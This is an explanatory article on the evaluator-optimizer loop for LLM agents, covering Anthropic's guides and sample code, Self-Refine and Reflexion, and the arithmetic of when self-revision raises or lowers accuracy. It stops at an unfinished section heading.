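# The evaluator-optimizer workflow for LLM agents, and when self-critique helps or harms decisions

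## What the evaluator-optimizer workflow is

In the evaluator-optimizer workflow, a program asks a large language model (LLM) for an answer, then makes a second request asking a model to judge that answer and criticize it if it falls short. The program uses the criticism to request a revision, which is judged in the same way. This repeats until an answer passes or the program reaches a limit on the number of attempts. The AI company Anthropic named the workflow in December 2024, though researchers had been running loops of this kind for two years by then.

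Each request of this sort is a *call*. A model works only from the text it receives in the current call, so an ordinary program, which developers call a *harness*, has to decide what text goes into each call, run any tools specified in the model's output (such as a web search), and decide when to call the model again. A single model can act as both author and critic because the two roles differ only in the instructions and material that the harness supplies.

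### Workflows and agents

The name "evaluator-optimizer" comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, published on 19 December 2024. The next day, in a post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison complained that everybody used the word "agent" but few people defined it, and praised the guide for settling on a meaning. The guide calls all arrangements of models and tools "agentic systems" and divides them into two kinds. In a *workflow*, models and tools follow "predefined code paths" set by a programmer. In an *agent*, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

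A program that answers customers' emails is a workflow if its programmer wrote a rule that every draft goes to a reviewer before it is sent. It is an agent if the model chooses, for each email, whether to look something up, ask for a review or simply reply. In practice, programs mix the two freely, because a step of a workflow can be an agent with its own tools.

The guide describes five workflows. In prompt chaining, each call works on the output of the previous one. In routing, a first step sorts the input and sends it to a specialised follow-up. In parallelization, several calls run at once and the program combines their results. In orchestrator-workers, one model breaks up a task and hands the pieces to others. In evaluator-optimizer, one call writes a response and another "provides evaluation and feedback in a loop". Unlike a prompt chain, which ends after its last step, this workflow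 can send a response back for revision, so the number of calls depends on the evaluator's assessment.

The call that writes the answer is the *optimizer*. The name is slightly odd because this call also writes the first draft, and Anthropic's later guides mostly use *generator* instead. The call that judges the answer is the *evaluator*, and a *round* is one evaluation followed by one revision. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the same loop "generator-verifier" and ranks it among the most widely deployed ways of combining agents. A month later, Anthropic was selling it as a product feature called "outcomes", in which the evaluator is called a "grader". LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, also has a version with a grader and a written rubric, and likens it to the /goal command in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

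### When Anthropic recommends it

Schluntz and Zhang give two signs that a task suits the loop: the model's answers demonstrably improve when a human spells out what is wrong with them, and a model can supply that kind of criticism itself. Their sample code, Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), repeats both conditions in nearly the same words.

A task can meet one condition without the other. For example, a model may be able to repair a faulty proof when a mathematician points to the bad line, but be unable to find that line itself. Developers can easily test whether criticism helps the model by writing some and looking at the revision. Testing whether the model can produce useful criticism itself takes more work, because plausible criticism looks much like correct criticism.

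In literary translation, for example, a translating model may miss nuances on the first pass that an evaluating model can catch. In a complex search that takes several rounds of searching and reading, the evaluator decides whether the material gathered is enough or another search is worthwhile. The search example stretches the pattern a little, since the evaluator is judging completeness more than correctness.

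Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) gives fuller advice. It recommends the loop where a model can apply clear, measurable criteria consistently, and where the gap between a first attempt and a finished one is big enough to justify the extra time and tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). Its examples are more businesslike than the earlier ones, with an evaluator checking documentation against the code it describes, customer emails for tone and company policy, and database queries for efficiency and security holes. The April guide adds, as a rule of thumb, that the loop suits work in which avoiding a wrong output is worth the expense of another attempt.

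The list of cases to avoid is longer:

- first attempts that are already good enough
- applications that must respond immediately
- routine jobs such as basic classification
- criteria too subjective for a model to apply the same way twice
- budgets that cannot absorb the extra calls
- any check that a deterministic tool can make

The last item matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a deterministic tool gives the same verdict on the same input every time. A linter, a program that scans code for breaches of style rules, finishes in moments, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by a confident explanation. A language model doing the same job would be slower and less reliable. *Building Effective AI Agents*, the Anthropic white paper that accompanies the March guide, also warns against using evaluators that lack the domain expertise to give useful feedback, which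 restates the second sign of fit as a prohibition.

The advice on subjective criteria is not quite consistent. The white paper recommends the loop for literary translation, which is highly subjective, but advises against it where criteria are "subjective or unclear". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announces the "outcomes" feature, also offers the loop for judging whether copy matches a brand's voice. The two positions can be reconciled if the problem is vague criteria, whatever the subject. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the manual for the feature, contrasts a usable criterion, "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values", with a useless one, "The data looks good". Taste is harder to specify than a column of prices, but a developer can still replace "is this well written?" with a list of house rules and check each one. It is unclear how much of good writing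 such rules can capture.

The March guide recommends first trying the task as a single call. If the result is good enough, no loop is needed. If it isn't, the single call serves as the baseline for measuring the loop, which Anthropic advises adding only when the improvement is measurable. The loop also requires more calls. In the white paper's example of generating documentation, the process typically takes two to four cycles, which means at least four calls where a plain request needs one.

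In Anthropic's internal tests, "outcomes" raised the share of tasks completed successfully by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It raised success at producing Word documents by 8.4% and PowerPoint files by 10.1%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the announcement gives neither the tasks nor the number of calls on each side, so it is unclear whether the criticism or the additional attempts produced the gains. The larger gains on hard problems fit what an Anthropic engineer reported in March 2026 after months of building applications with a separate evaluator. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout a build. Its successor, Opus 4.6, handled many of the same tasks well alone, and on those the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead", though it still helped on the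 parts that remained difficult. A measurement of the loop's value therefore applies to one task and one model, and a developer who upgrades the model has to repeat it.

### Earlier versions of the loop

The first well-known use of critique and revision was to produce training data, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave an Anthropic model some 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, some written by people and many more generated by a model. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, following a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Because the number of revisions was fixed, the loop did not need a verdict on the answer to end. In March 2023, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to improving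 answers at the time of use: a single model drafts, writes feedback and refines, for at most four iterations, and can itself signal that no more refinement is needed. The same month, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an actor, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and a third model that turns a failing score into a written lesson. The actor starts the task again with the lesson in its memory, and the cycle ends when the evaluator judges an attempt correct.

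These papers raised the question of when and why self-critique helps, which later research took up. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For their larger models, asking directly for a revision without a criticism worked about as well. Madaan and colleagues found large gains on some tasks and almost none on others. With GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the loop raised the preference score for dialogue responses from 25.4 to 74.6, but the share of grade-school math problems solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. They attributed the small gain in math to the model's inability to tell whether a solution contained an error. When an outside source supplied that information, the gain rose to 5% or more.

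### How an evaluator can be wrong

An evaluator that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of mistakes. It can reject an answer that is correct or good enough for the purpose (a *false rejection*), or accept one that is neither (a *false acceptance*).

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a small demonstration from May 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. A second instance of the model, which saw the brief and a rubric but none of the writer's reasoning, opened every cited source and checked the quotations. It rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges (what utilities bill for peak power) and took a charging company's net loss from a news article, when the rubric required the company's quarterly or annual report. The writer then cited a document from the US securities regulator's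 website that looked like the right sort of source, but the evaluator rejected it because it was a press release the company had filed there. The third version cited the annual report and passed, about thirteen minutes after the start. A slightly looser rubric would have let the second version pass, while a stricter one might have kept the evaluator sending the brief back over trifles.

Nowicki and Bhat consider an evaluator that is too lenient worse than one that is too strict. The strict one "costs you an extra loop", whereas the lenient one accepts a bad answer and ends the loop. That is right as long as the extra loop does no damage. But a generator that receives criticism will usually change something, and if the answer was already correct, the change may make it wrong.

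How often either mistake happens depends heavily on what information the evaluator has. The evaluator in the charging example was the same model as the writer, so this was *self-critique*, even though the two ran in separate calls. But the evaluator also fetched web pages, which could contradict the brief. Information from outside the model, such as web pages, test results, tool output or a person's comments, is *external feedback*. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, coined the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model revising its answer using only its own abilities. They count comments from a different model as external. Those comments do give the generator new information, but they are still one model's judgement and can be mistaken in ways that a failed test seldom is.

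One comparison in their paper shows how much the result depends on who judges the answers. In August 2023 they tested GPT-4 on 200 grade-school mathematics problems, and 95.5% of its first answers were right. They then had it review and revise its answers in two ways. In the first, the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as it was correct, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. In the second, GPT-4 decided for itself whether to keep its answer, and accuracy fell to 89% after two rounds. The first method could not lower accuracy, because it never revised a correct answer, and it has little practical use, because anyone with the answer key doesn't need the model. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the same model wrote the revisions in both cases, and the difference was who decided whether an answer needed revising. An evaluator-optimizer loop adds that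 decision to every answer, and the decision can be wrong. Whether the loop beats a single call depends on how often it accepts bad answers or rejects good ones, and on what the generator does to an answer that needed no change.

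## How the loop runs, step by step

Along with its December 2024 guide, Anthropic published a short Python program that runs the whole loop. One function calls the generator, another calls the evaluator, and a third passes text between them.

The generator receives the task and general instructions. It must put its understanding of the task and its plan in one pair of tags and its answer in another, so that the program can separate them. The program then sends the evaluator the task, the answer and a list of criteria, but not the generator's notes, so the reasoning behind a draft cannot affect the evaluation. The evaluator replies with feedback and a verdict of PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL. If the verdict is PASS, the program returns the draft. Otherwise, it calls the generator again with the task, every draft so far and the latest feedback.

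```
draft = generator(instructions, task)
drafts = [draft]
repeat:
    verdict, feedback = evaluator(criteria, task, draft)
    if verdict is exactly "PASS": return draft
    draft = generator(instructions, drafts, feedback, task)
    add draft to drafts
```

If the nth draft passes, the loop has made 2n calls. The generator's prompt gets longer each time because it contains all the earlier drafts. Over four revisions, the generator reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 drafts' worth of text, while the evaluator reads one draft per call.

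The program keeps old drafts but discards old feedback. When the generator writes its third draft, its input includes the first two drafts but not the criticism of the first, so it may reintroduce a fault it has already fixed. The evaluator has no history, so it can't check whether a revision addressed its last feedback, and its feedback may call for more detail in one round and less in the next.

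The program checks only whether the verdict is PASS and doesn't send the verdict to the generator, so NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT and FAIL have the same effect. If the evaluator returns FAIL because the task is impossible, the generator still writes another draft, just as it would if the evaluator had returned NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT because of an unclear variable name.

The comparison with "PASS" can also fail when the evaluator has approved the draft. The function that reads the tags is in a separate helper file, and in a copy of that file on Glama, a directory of AI tools, it doesn't trim spaces or line breaks. If the evaluator writes PASS on its own line between the tags, the extracted text includes the line breaks, so the comparison fails and the program sends back the approved draft. If the evaluator omits the tags, the function returns an empty string, which also counts as a rejection. The same copy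 limits each reply to 4,096 tokens. A draft that exceeds the limit loses its closing tag, and the evaluator then receives an empty answer.

These bugs are easy to fix, and the program is only a teaching example. But they all lead to more rounds, which the program doesn't limit. An evaluator that always put its verdict on a separate line would keep the loop going until a call failed or someone stopped it.

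The evaluator's instructions can also lead to endless rejection. They allow a PASS only if the draft meets all the criteria and the evaluator has "no further suggestions for improvements", but almost any work leaves room for a suggestion. Small changes in wording can matter too. AI4RA's *LLM as a Judge*, from a University of Idaho project, warns that telling a model to "be a tough critic" instead of asking for its assessment can change its verdict.

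### The stack example

The sample task, a standard interview question for programmers, is to build a stack that can also report its smallest item. A stack is a pile where a program adds items to the top (push) and removes them from the top (pop). Every operation must take constant time, meaning it takes no longer on a pile of a million items than on a pile of ten, so searching the whole pile for the smallest item would be too slow.

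The generator's first draft solves this with a second stack that records the minimums. Whenever a new item is less than or equal to the current minimum, the code also adds it to the second stack. If a program pushes 5, 3, 7 and 3, the main stack holds all four numbers and the second holds 5, 3 and 3. Popping the last 3 removes a 3 from each stack. The top of the second stack is still 3, which is correct because the main stack still contains another 3.

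The evaluator's feedback describes this algorithm as "correct and efficient", but the verdict is NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT. The feedback calls for an error message when a program pops an empty stack (the draft did nothing), written descriptions of each function, more type hints (labels that tell readers what kind of value to expect) and some handling of invalid input. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but one request is mistaken because the draft's pop function already had the type hint.

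In making the requested changes, the second draft adds a rule that the stack may store only integers, which the task did not require. The first draft would store a price of 2.50, but the second stops with an error. The new documentation also says incorrectly that pop returns the top item after removing it. Neither draft's pop returns the item, although the equivalent function for Python's own lists does, and the feedback doesn't mention this. As a result, a caller can retrieve a value from the stack only when it is the minimum. The published output ends with the second draft, without a second verdict.

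The first draft met the task as written, but the evaluator's criteria include "style and best practices", so the missing descriptions were a fair reason to reject it. The generator never received those criteria. Its prompt contains only the task and the output format, so the first round partly served to tell it things that the programmer could have put in the prompt.

A programmer can also narrow what the evaluator looks for. Nowicki and Bhat recommend giving it a list of things to ignore, because otherwise it focuses too much on style, existing problems and demands outside the task's scope. In the stack example, telling the evaluator not to request features that the task doesn't mention might have prevented the integer rule.

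### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine, the 2023 method of Madaan and colleagues, has the same structure, with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and refining:

```
draft[0] = model(drafting prompt, task)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    feedback[t] = model(feedback prompt, task, draft[t])
    if stop(feedback[t], t): return draft[t]
    draft[t+1] = model(refining prompt, task,
                       draft[0], feedback[0], ..., draft[t], feedback[t])
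```

Unlike Anthropic's sample, Self-Refine keeps each draft next to its feedback, so the model's input shows what it has tried and what was wrong with it. The signal to stop can be a score in the model's feedback.

The prompts rely mainly on examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a particular change. When a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, good feedback identifies the slow loop and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2. To test how much this specificity mattered, Madaan and colleagues replaced the specific feedback with generic advice, and then with no feedback at all. ChatGPT's score for rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2 with generic advice and to zero with no feedback. Its score for making code faster fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic advice and to 24.8 with no feedback, so most of what it achieved on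 the coding task did not depend on the feedback.

Reflexion, the method of Shinn and colleagues, stores written lessons between attempts instead of revising a draft:

```
memory = []
repeat:
    attempt = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(attempt)
    if score means success: return attempt
    lesson = self_reflection(attempt, score, memory)
    add lesson to memory, dropping the oldest if memory is full
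```

The actor (the generator in this scheme) usually has one to three lessons in its memory. Starting afresh suits tasks in which an attempt is a series of actions, because an agent cannot remove a wrong action from a sequence it has already carried out.

One of the tests was ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where an agent has to do things like find a spatula or chill a tomato in the fridge. Agents often failed because they acted as if they were holding an object they had never picked up, and they couldn't trace later problems back to that mistake. The best evaluator here was a simple hand-written rule that made the agent reflect if it had repeated the same action with the same result more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials.

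Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the written lesson was better than a plain record of the last attempt. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the lesson gave an improvement 8 percentage points larger than the record alone did. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, so the model wrote lessons only about wrong answers. Without an answer key, it might have treated correct answers as mistakes and drawn lessons from them.

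*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that still uses Reflexion's components. Its memory holds at most three lessons and drops the oldest first. Its evaluator gives a score after each action, so the agent can change course before finishing the task.

### The loop in Anthropic's products

Developers no longer have to write the loop themselves. Two Anthropic products now run one natively.

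The first is "outcomes", a feature of Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. A developer writes a description of the work and a rubric. The agent works from the description. For each draft the service starts a new grader, set up as in the fast-charger example, which assesses each criterion in the rubric separately, and its explanation goes back to the writer. According to Anthropic's manual, a cycle can end in five ways:

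- *satisfied*: the draft meets the rubric and the work ends
- *needs_revision*: the writer starts another version
- *max_iterations_reached*: the loop has used up its rounds (three by default, 20 at most)
- *failed*: the rubric doesn't fit the work, for instance because it contradicts the description
- *interrupted*: the user stopped the process

This loop adds a limit to the 2024 sample and gives "failed" a separate meaning. If the description asks for text in the reply but the rubric requires a file, no rewrite can satisfy both, so the service stops.

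The writer gets the description but not the rubric, so its draft can be rejected on criteria it has never seen. In the fast-charger example, the description specified only "named-operator economics", and the writer learned which kind of source the rubric required when the grader rejected its draft. A developer can also show the writer the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat accept that this "helps the writer aim better", but they don't think it can replace the grader. A writer that has the criteria will still report success whenever it judges that it has succeeded, without reopening the pages it cited to check the quotations.

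The feature is also used for matters of taste. Anthropic's launch announcement gives the example of Spiral, a writing agent that scores every draft against its owner's editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only the drafts that pass.

The other product is Claude Code's /goal command. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass," and the agent starts work. After each turn, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason: the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with that reason as guidance; otherwise, the loop ends.

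This evaluator sees only the conversation and cannot run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. "All tests pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the transcript. If the results don't appear, the evaluator can rely only on the agent's claim that the tests passed. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) also recommends including a limit in the condition, such as "stop after 5 tries".

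### Design choices

All of these systems draft, judge and revise. They differ in what does the judging, what information the judge receives and what form its output takes.

The simplest arrangement uses the same model for both roles, as Self-Refine does, but the critic is then likely to share the generator's gaps. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the source of the criticism has the same blind spots as the generator. If the generator doesn't know a fact, a second call to the same model will not supply it. A different model may do better, though it need not be larger. The /goal command uses a small evaluator to keep costs down, which is reasonable for reading a test result but less so for finding a subtle error in a proof.

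*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) tests whether a critic contributes anything by running each pipeline twice, once with a very small critic (a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters) and once with no critic, so that the refining model revises the draft without feedback. The difference between the two scores measures how much the criticism adds beyond a second try. A developer can run the same test on any loop by leaving the feedback blank.

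Another choice is whether the evaluator works in the author's conversation or in a new one. *Loop engineering* recommends a new one for code review, because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this by having a model review its work again in the same session or in a fresh one. A second review in the same session was not clearly better than a single review, but a review in a fresh session was better than the repeated one. The two conditions also differed in the language of the review, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of a fresh session.

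A fresh evaluator has only the information the harness passes to it. That is enough in Anthropic's sample, where the whole task fits in a few lines. In a long conversation, the user's requirements may be scattered over many messages, and an evaluator that doesn't receive them may reject a draft for doing what the user wanted. LangChain's rubric feature instead has a separate grader model review the transcript. The transcript contains evidence the grader needs, such as test output, but also the generator's justifications for its work.

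The evaluator's answer can be a verdict or a score. A program can easily act on a verdict, but a score also shows how close a draft came and lets the program compare drafts. Madaan and colleagues used scores to compare the acronyms a model generated, because a revision could improve one quality and spoil another. A developer framework that adapts Anthropic's pattern stops when the evaluator's quality rating reaches a set level. Somebody has to choose that level, and it means little unless the evaluator rates similar work similarly. In Outcomes, the grader judges each criterion separately instead of giving a single overall score. In the stack example, by contrast, one verdict covered correctness, speed and style, so complaints about style were enough to send back code that the evaluator had judged correct.

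A harness can also use several evaluators, but it then needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose that each of three evaluators wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve a draft, the harness accepts only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of bad drafts, but it rejects 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of good ones. If two approvals are enough, it accepts 21.6% of bad drafts and rejects 2.8% of good ones. So the unanimous rule suits work in which a bad answer does serious harm and an unneeded revision does little.

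The independence that calculation assumes is hard to get. Three calls to one model will tend to miss the same errors, so the second and third add cost but little information. Tayal and colleagues report that distributing criticism among several models works only when the models are genuinely diverse, and that current methods in which models debate one another do not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

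Finally, the judge can be a script instead of a model. In Claude Code, a developer can set up a "Stop hook", a check run by either a script or a model whenever the agent is about to finish. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats the two kinds of judge as separate patterns. When a model judges quality, the pattern is a short chain of critiques, and the paper reports that production systems usually settle on one or two. The paper uses "loop" only for processes that continue until a test suite or some other deterministic check passes.

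For the stack, a script could push and pop thousands of random numbers and compare the reported minimum with the true one after every step. The first draft would pass. The script would not check the documentation, so a developer who cares about that could run the script first and call a model only on drafts that pass, with instructions to comment on the documentation and leave the algorithm alone.

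## When another round of revision raises or lowers accuracy

A round of revision repairs some wrong answers and breaks some correct ones, and accuracy rises or falls by the difference. The *recovery rate*, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes correct. The *harm rate*, H, is the share of initially correct answers that it makes wrong. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, one round changes accuracy by

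```
change = (1 − A) × R − A × H
```

The first term is the share of all answers that revision changes from wrong to right, and the second is the share that it changes from right to wrong. This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any model and any task where someone can mark the answers right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and revision repairs 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its correct ones. If 800 of the first answers are correct, revision repairs 60 and breaks 40, and accuracy rises by 2 points. If 900 are correct, it repairs 30 and breaks 45, and accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The repair and break rates are the same in both cases, but the second has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to break.

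Revision therefore raises accuracy only if R is greater than H × A/(1 − A). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The recovery rate must exceed 3 times the harm rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. The table gives the highest harm rate at which revision does not lower accuracy.

| Accuracy of first answers | Highest harm rate if revision repairs 35% of errors | Highest harm rate if it repairs every error |
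|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 100% |
| 75% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

The more accurate the first answers are, the lower the harm rate must be for another round of revision to raise accuracy. Upgrading only the generator can therefore turn a useful loop into a harmful one. The recovery rate may also fall, because the errors that a strong model still makes tend to be hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) compared three older models and found that the most accurate one repaired 16.7% of its errors, while the other two repaired 26.8% and 29.1%.

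Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 fit this arithmetic. When the model reviewed its own answers, its score fell from 191 out of 200 to 183 in the first round. Those totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but Reitich calculates the possible range. Only nine answers were wrong initially, so a net loss of eight means that revision broke between 8 and 17 correct answers, a harm rate of 4.2% to 8.9%. Even if revision had fixed all nine errors, any harm rate above 4.7% would have lowered accuracy.

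Newer models face the same constraint. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested several on math and general reasoning. Repeated self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change it for o4-mini, and lowered it for GPT-5 and several others. The models that held steady or improved had harm rates below about 0.5%, while those that lost accuracy had higher rates.

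### Two Llama models with the same recovery rate

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) reports the largest set of measurements. Zhang had 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download) answer questions and then revise their answers once without any new information. The questions came from three benchmarks. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage of text, GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Some models have no result on some benchmarks, which leaves 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

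Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. On BoolQ, the models began at 78% to 91%, so they had few errors to repair. Most BoolQ losses were under one percentage point, and the largest gain was 1.7 points. A few losses were severe, including Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 80.8% to 72.3% and Devstral 2's from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so Devstral 2's score probably reflects missing or unreadable answers, which Zhang marks as wrong, or a tendency to switch its first answer regardless of what it was.

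Two of Zhang's cases have almost exactly the same recovery rate and opposite results:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Correct answers broken | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

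The small model broke correct answers at more than three times the rate of the large one, but it still gained 25 points because it started with only 230 correct answers. Even if revision had broken all of them, the 381 repairs would have left it ahead. The large model needed a harm rate below 4.2% to break even, and at the small model's harm rate the large model would have lost about 13 points.

A model that starts with high accuracy can still improve through revision. Olmo-3.1-32B started at 85.8% on BoolQ and corrected only 20.7% of its errors, compared with 35% for Llama-3.1-70B. But it changed just 1.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

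The 25-point gain needs caution, though, because the starting score of 17% is suspiciously low. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% on the same benchmark for Llama3-8B, the previous version, and 91.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, for which Zhang reports 21.7%. Zhang's runs used different prompts, formats and length limits for different models, and at least one of the GSM8K runs limited the answer to 256 tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the model another chance to finish its working or put its answer in a readable form. In the 2024 measurements, revision raised Llama3-8B from 71.0% to 78.1%, which is a better guide to what a developer with a reasonable first prompt should expect.

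The gains on Corr2Cause are also doubtful because a model can score well by always answering "no". *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the causal claim is valid in only 18.57% of items, so answering "no" every time scores about 81%. Three of Zhang's models have the same initial score, 84.77%, which suggests that they did this. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% after revision may reflect better reasoning or just more "no" answers. The revision prompt instructed models to correct any answer that the stated correlations didn't justify, which could have encouraged them to answer "no" more often.

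### Repeated rounds

After one round, the correct answers are the ones that were correct and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and got repaired:

```
new A = A × (1 − H) + (1 − A) × R
```

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy keeps moving until repairs and breakages balance, when (1 − A)R = AH. Solving for A gives the level at which it settles:

```
limit = R / (R + H)
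```

The starting accuracy does not appear in this expression. A model that begins below its limit climbs towards it, and a model that begins above its limit sinks towards it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − R − H, so after t rounds accuracy is

```
A after t rounds = limit − (1 − R − H)^t × (limit − starting A)
```

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the limit is 0.350/(0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, it is 0.350/(0.350 + 0.054), or about 87%. The larger model has the higher limit, but its initial accuracy was already above that limit. Zhang ran only one round, so the later columns are projections that assume the rates stay constant.

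| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 54.7% | 60.1% | 63.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 86.5% |

Most of the change in accuracy comes in the early rounds of revision. Llama-3.1-8B would make more than half of its total gain in the first round and about a quarter in the second.

The formula comes from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025), which builds on two scores from their 2024 paper. The "confidence level" (CL) is the share of correct answers that survive revision, or 1 − H, and the "critique score" (CS) is the recovery rate, R. In their notation the limit is CS/(1 − CL + CS). They call it an upper bound, but it is one only when a model's initial accuracy is below it.

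The researchers tested the formula by measuring the rates in one round and using them to predict accuracy in the next few. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Mistral-7B and GLM4-9B, all now old models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks covering math, code, general knowledge and reading, though they did not run every model on every benchmark. In each round they asked the question again with the last answer in view. The measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve for all five rounds.

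When Llama3-8B repeatedly revised sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, all the sets reached the same accuracy. With the prompt changed to "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell with each round towards a lower limit.

If revision never breaks a correct answer, H is zero and the limit is 100%. Yang and colleagues used an answer key to simulate this, as Huang and colleagues had. With Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate and starting accuracy, five rounds without harm would raise accuracy to about 90%, compared with 64% at the model's actual harm rate.

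### Where the formula stops working

The formula depends on two assumptions. One is that the model sees only its latest answer, so earlier answers can't affect the next revision. That was true in the experiments, but Self-Refine and Anthropic's sample program both show the generator all of its earlier drafts. A generator that sees three failed attempts may avoid repeating them or may copy them, and either would change the rates as the loop goes on.

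The other assumption is that the rates stay constant. This is reasonable for a single question and a fixed prompt, but less so for a set of questions, because revision repairs the easy errors first. If 50 of 100 wrong answers have a 70% chance of repair in any round and the other 50 have no chance, the recovery rate in the first round is 35%. That leaves 65 wrong answers, only 15 of them repairable, so the recovery rate drops to 16% in the second round. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B over several rounds, so the effect was small there. But a developer who projects ten rounds from a measurement of one will probably be too optimistic.

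Reitich tested something similar on a two-step process. A Mistral model revised its answers to arithmetic problems and small systems of equations after seeing another model's solutions, and then a Qwen model checked and fixed the result. Reitich used rates from two sets of problems, averaged over all types, to predict the final accuracy on a third set. The predictions were off by 12 points for the systems of equations and 11 for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 2 and 6 points.

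The formula also doesn't fit a loop that stops when the evaluator approves an answer, because later rounds can't correct an approved answer or make it wrong. The limit describes a process that revises every answer in every round.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a process like that in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*. They apply the formula to one question at a time, so the limit is the share of drafts for that question that will be correct in the long run. If R is greater than H for that question, more than half of the late drafts will be correct, even if both rates are tiny. A majority vote over many drafts then picks the correct answer.

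They tried this with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school math competition. The model had failed nine of them even when it made 128 separate attempts and took the most common answer. Long chains of revision, run in parallel and followed by a vote, solved five of the nine, one of which took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens. The vote sometimes succeeded even when harm was more likely than recovery, because correct drafts share one answer, while wrong ones are spread over many. The method takes a lot of compute and suits tasks with short answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for essays.

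### What changes the two rates

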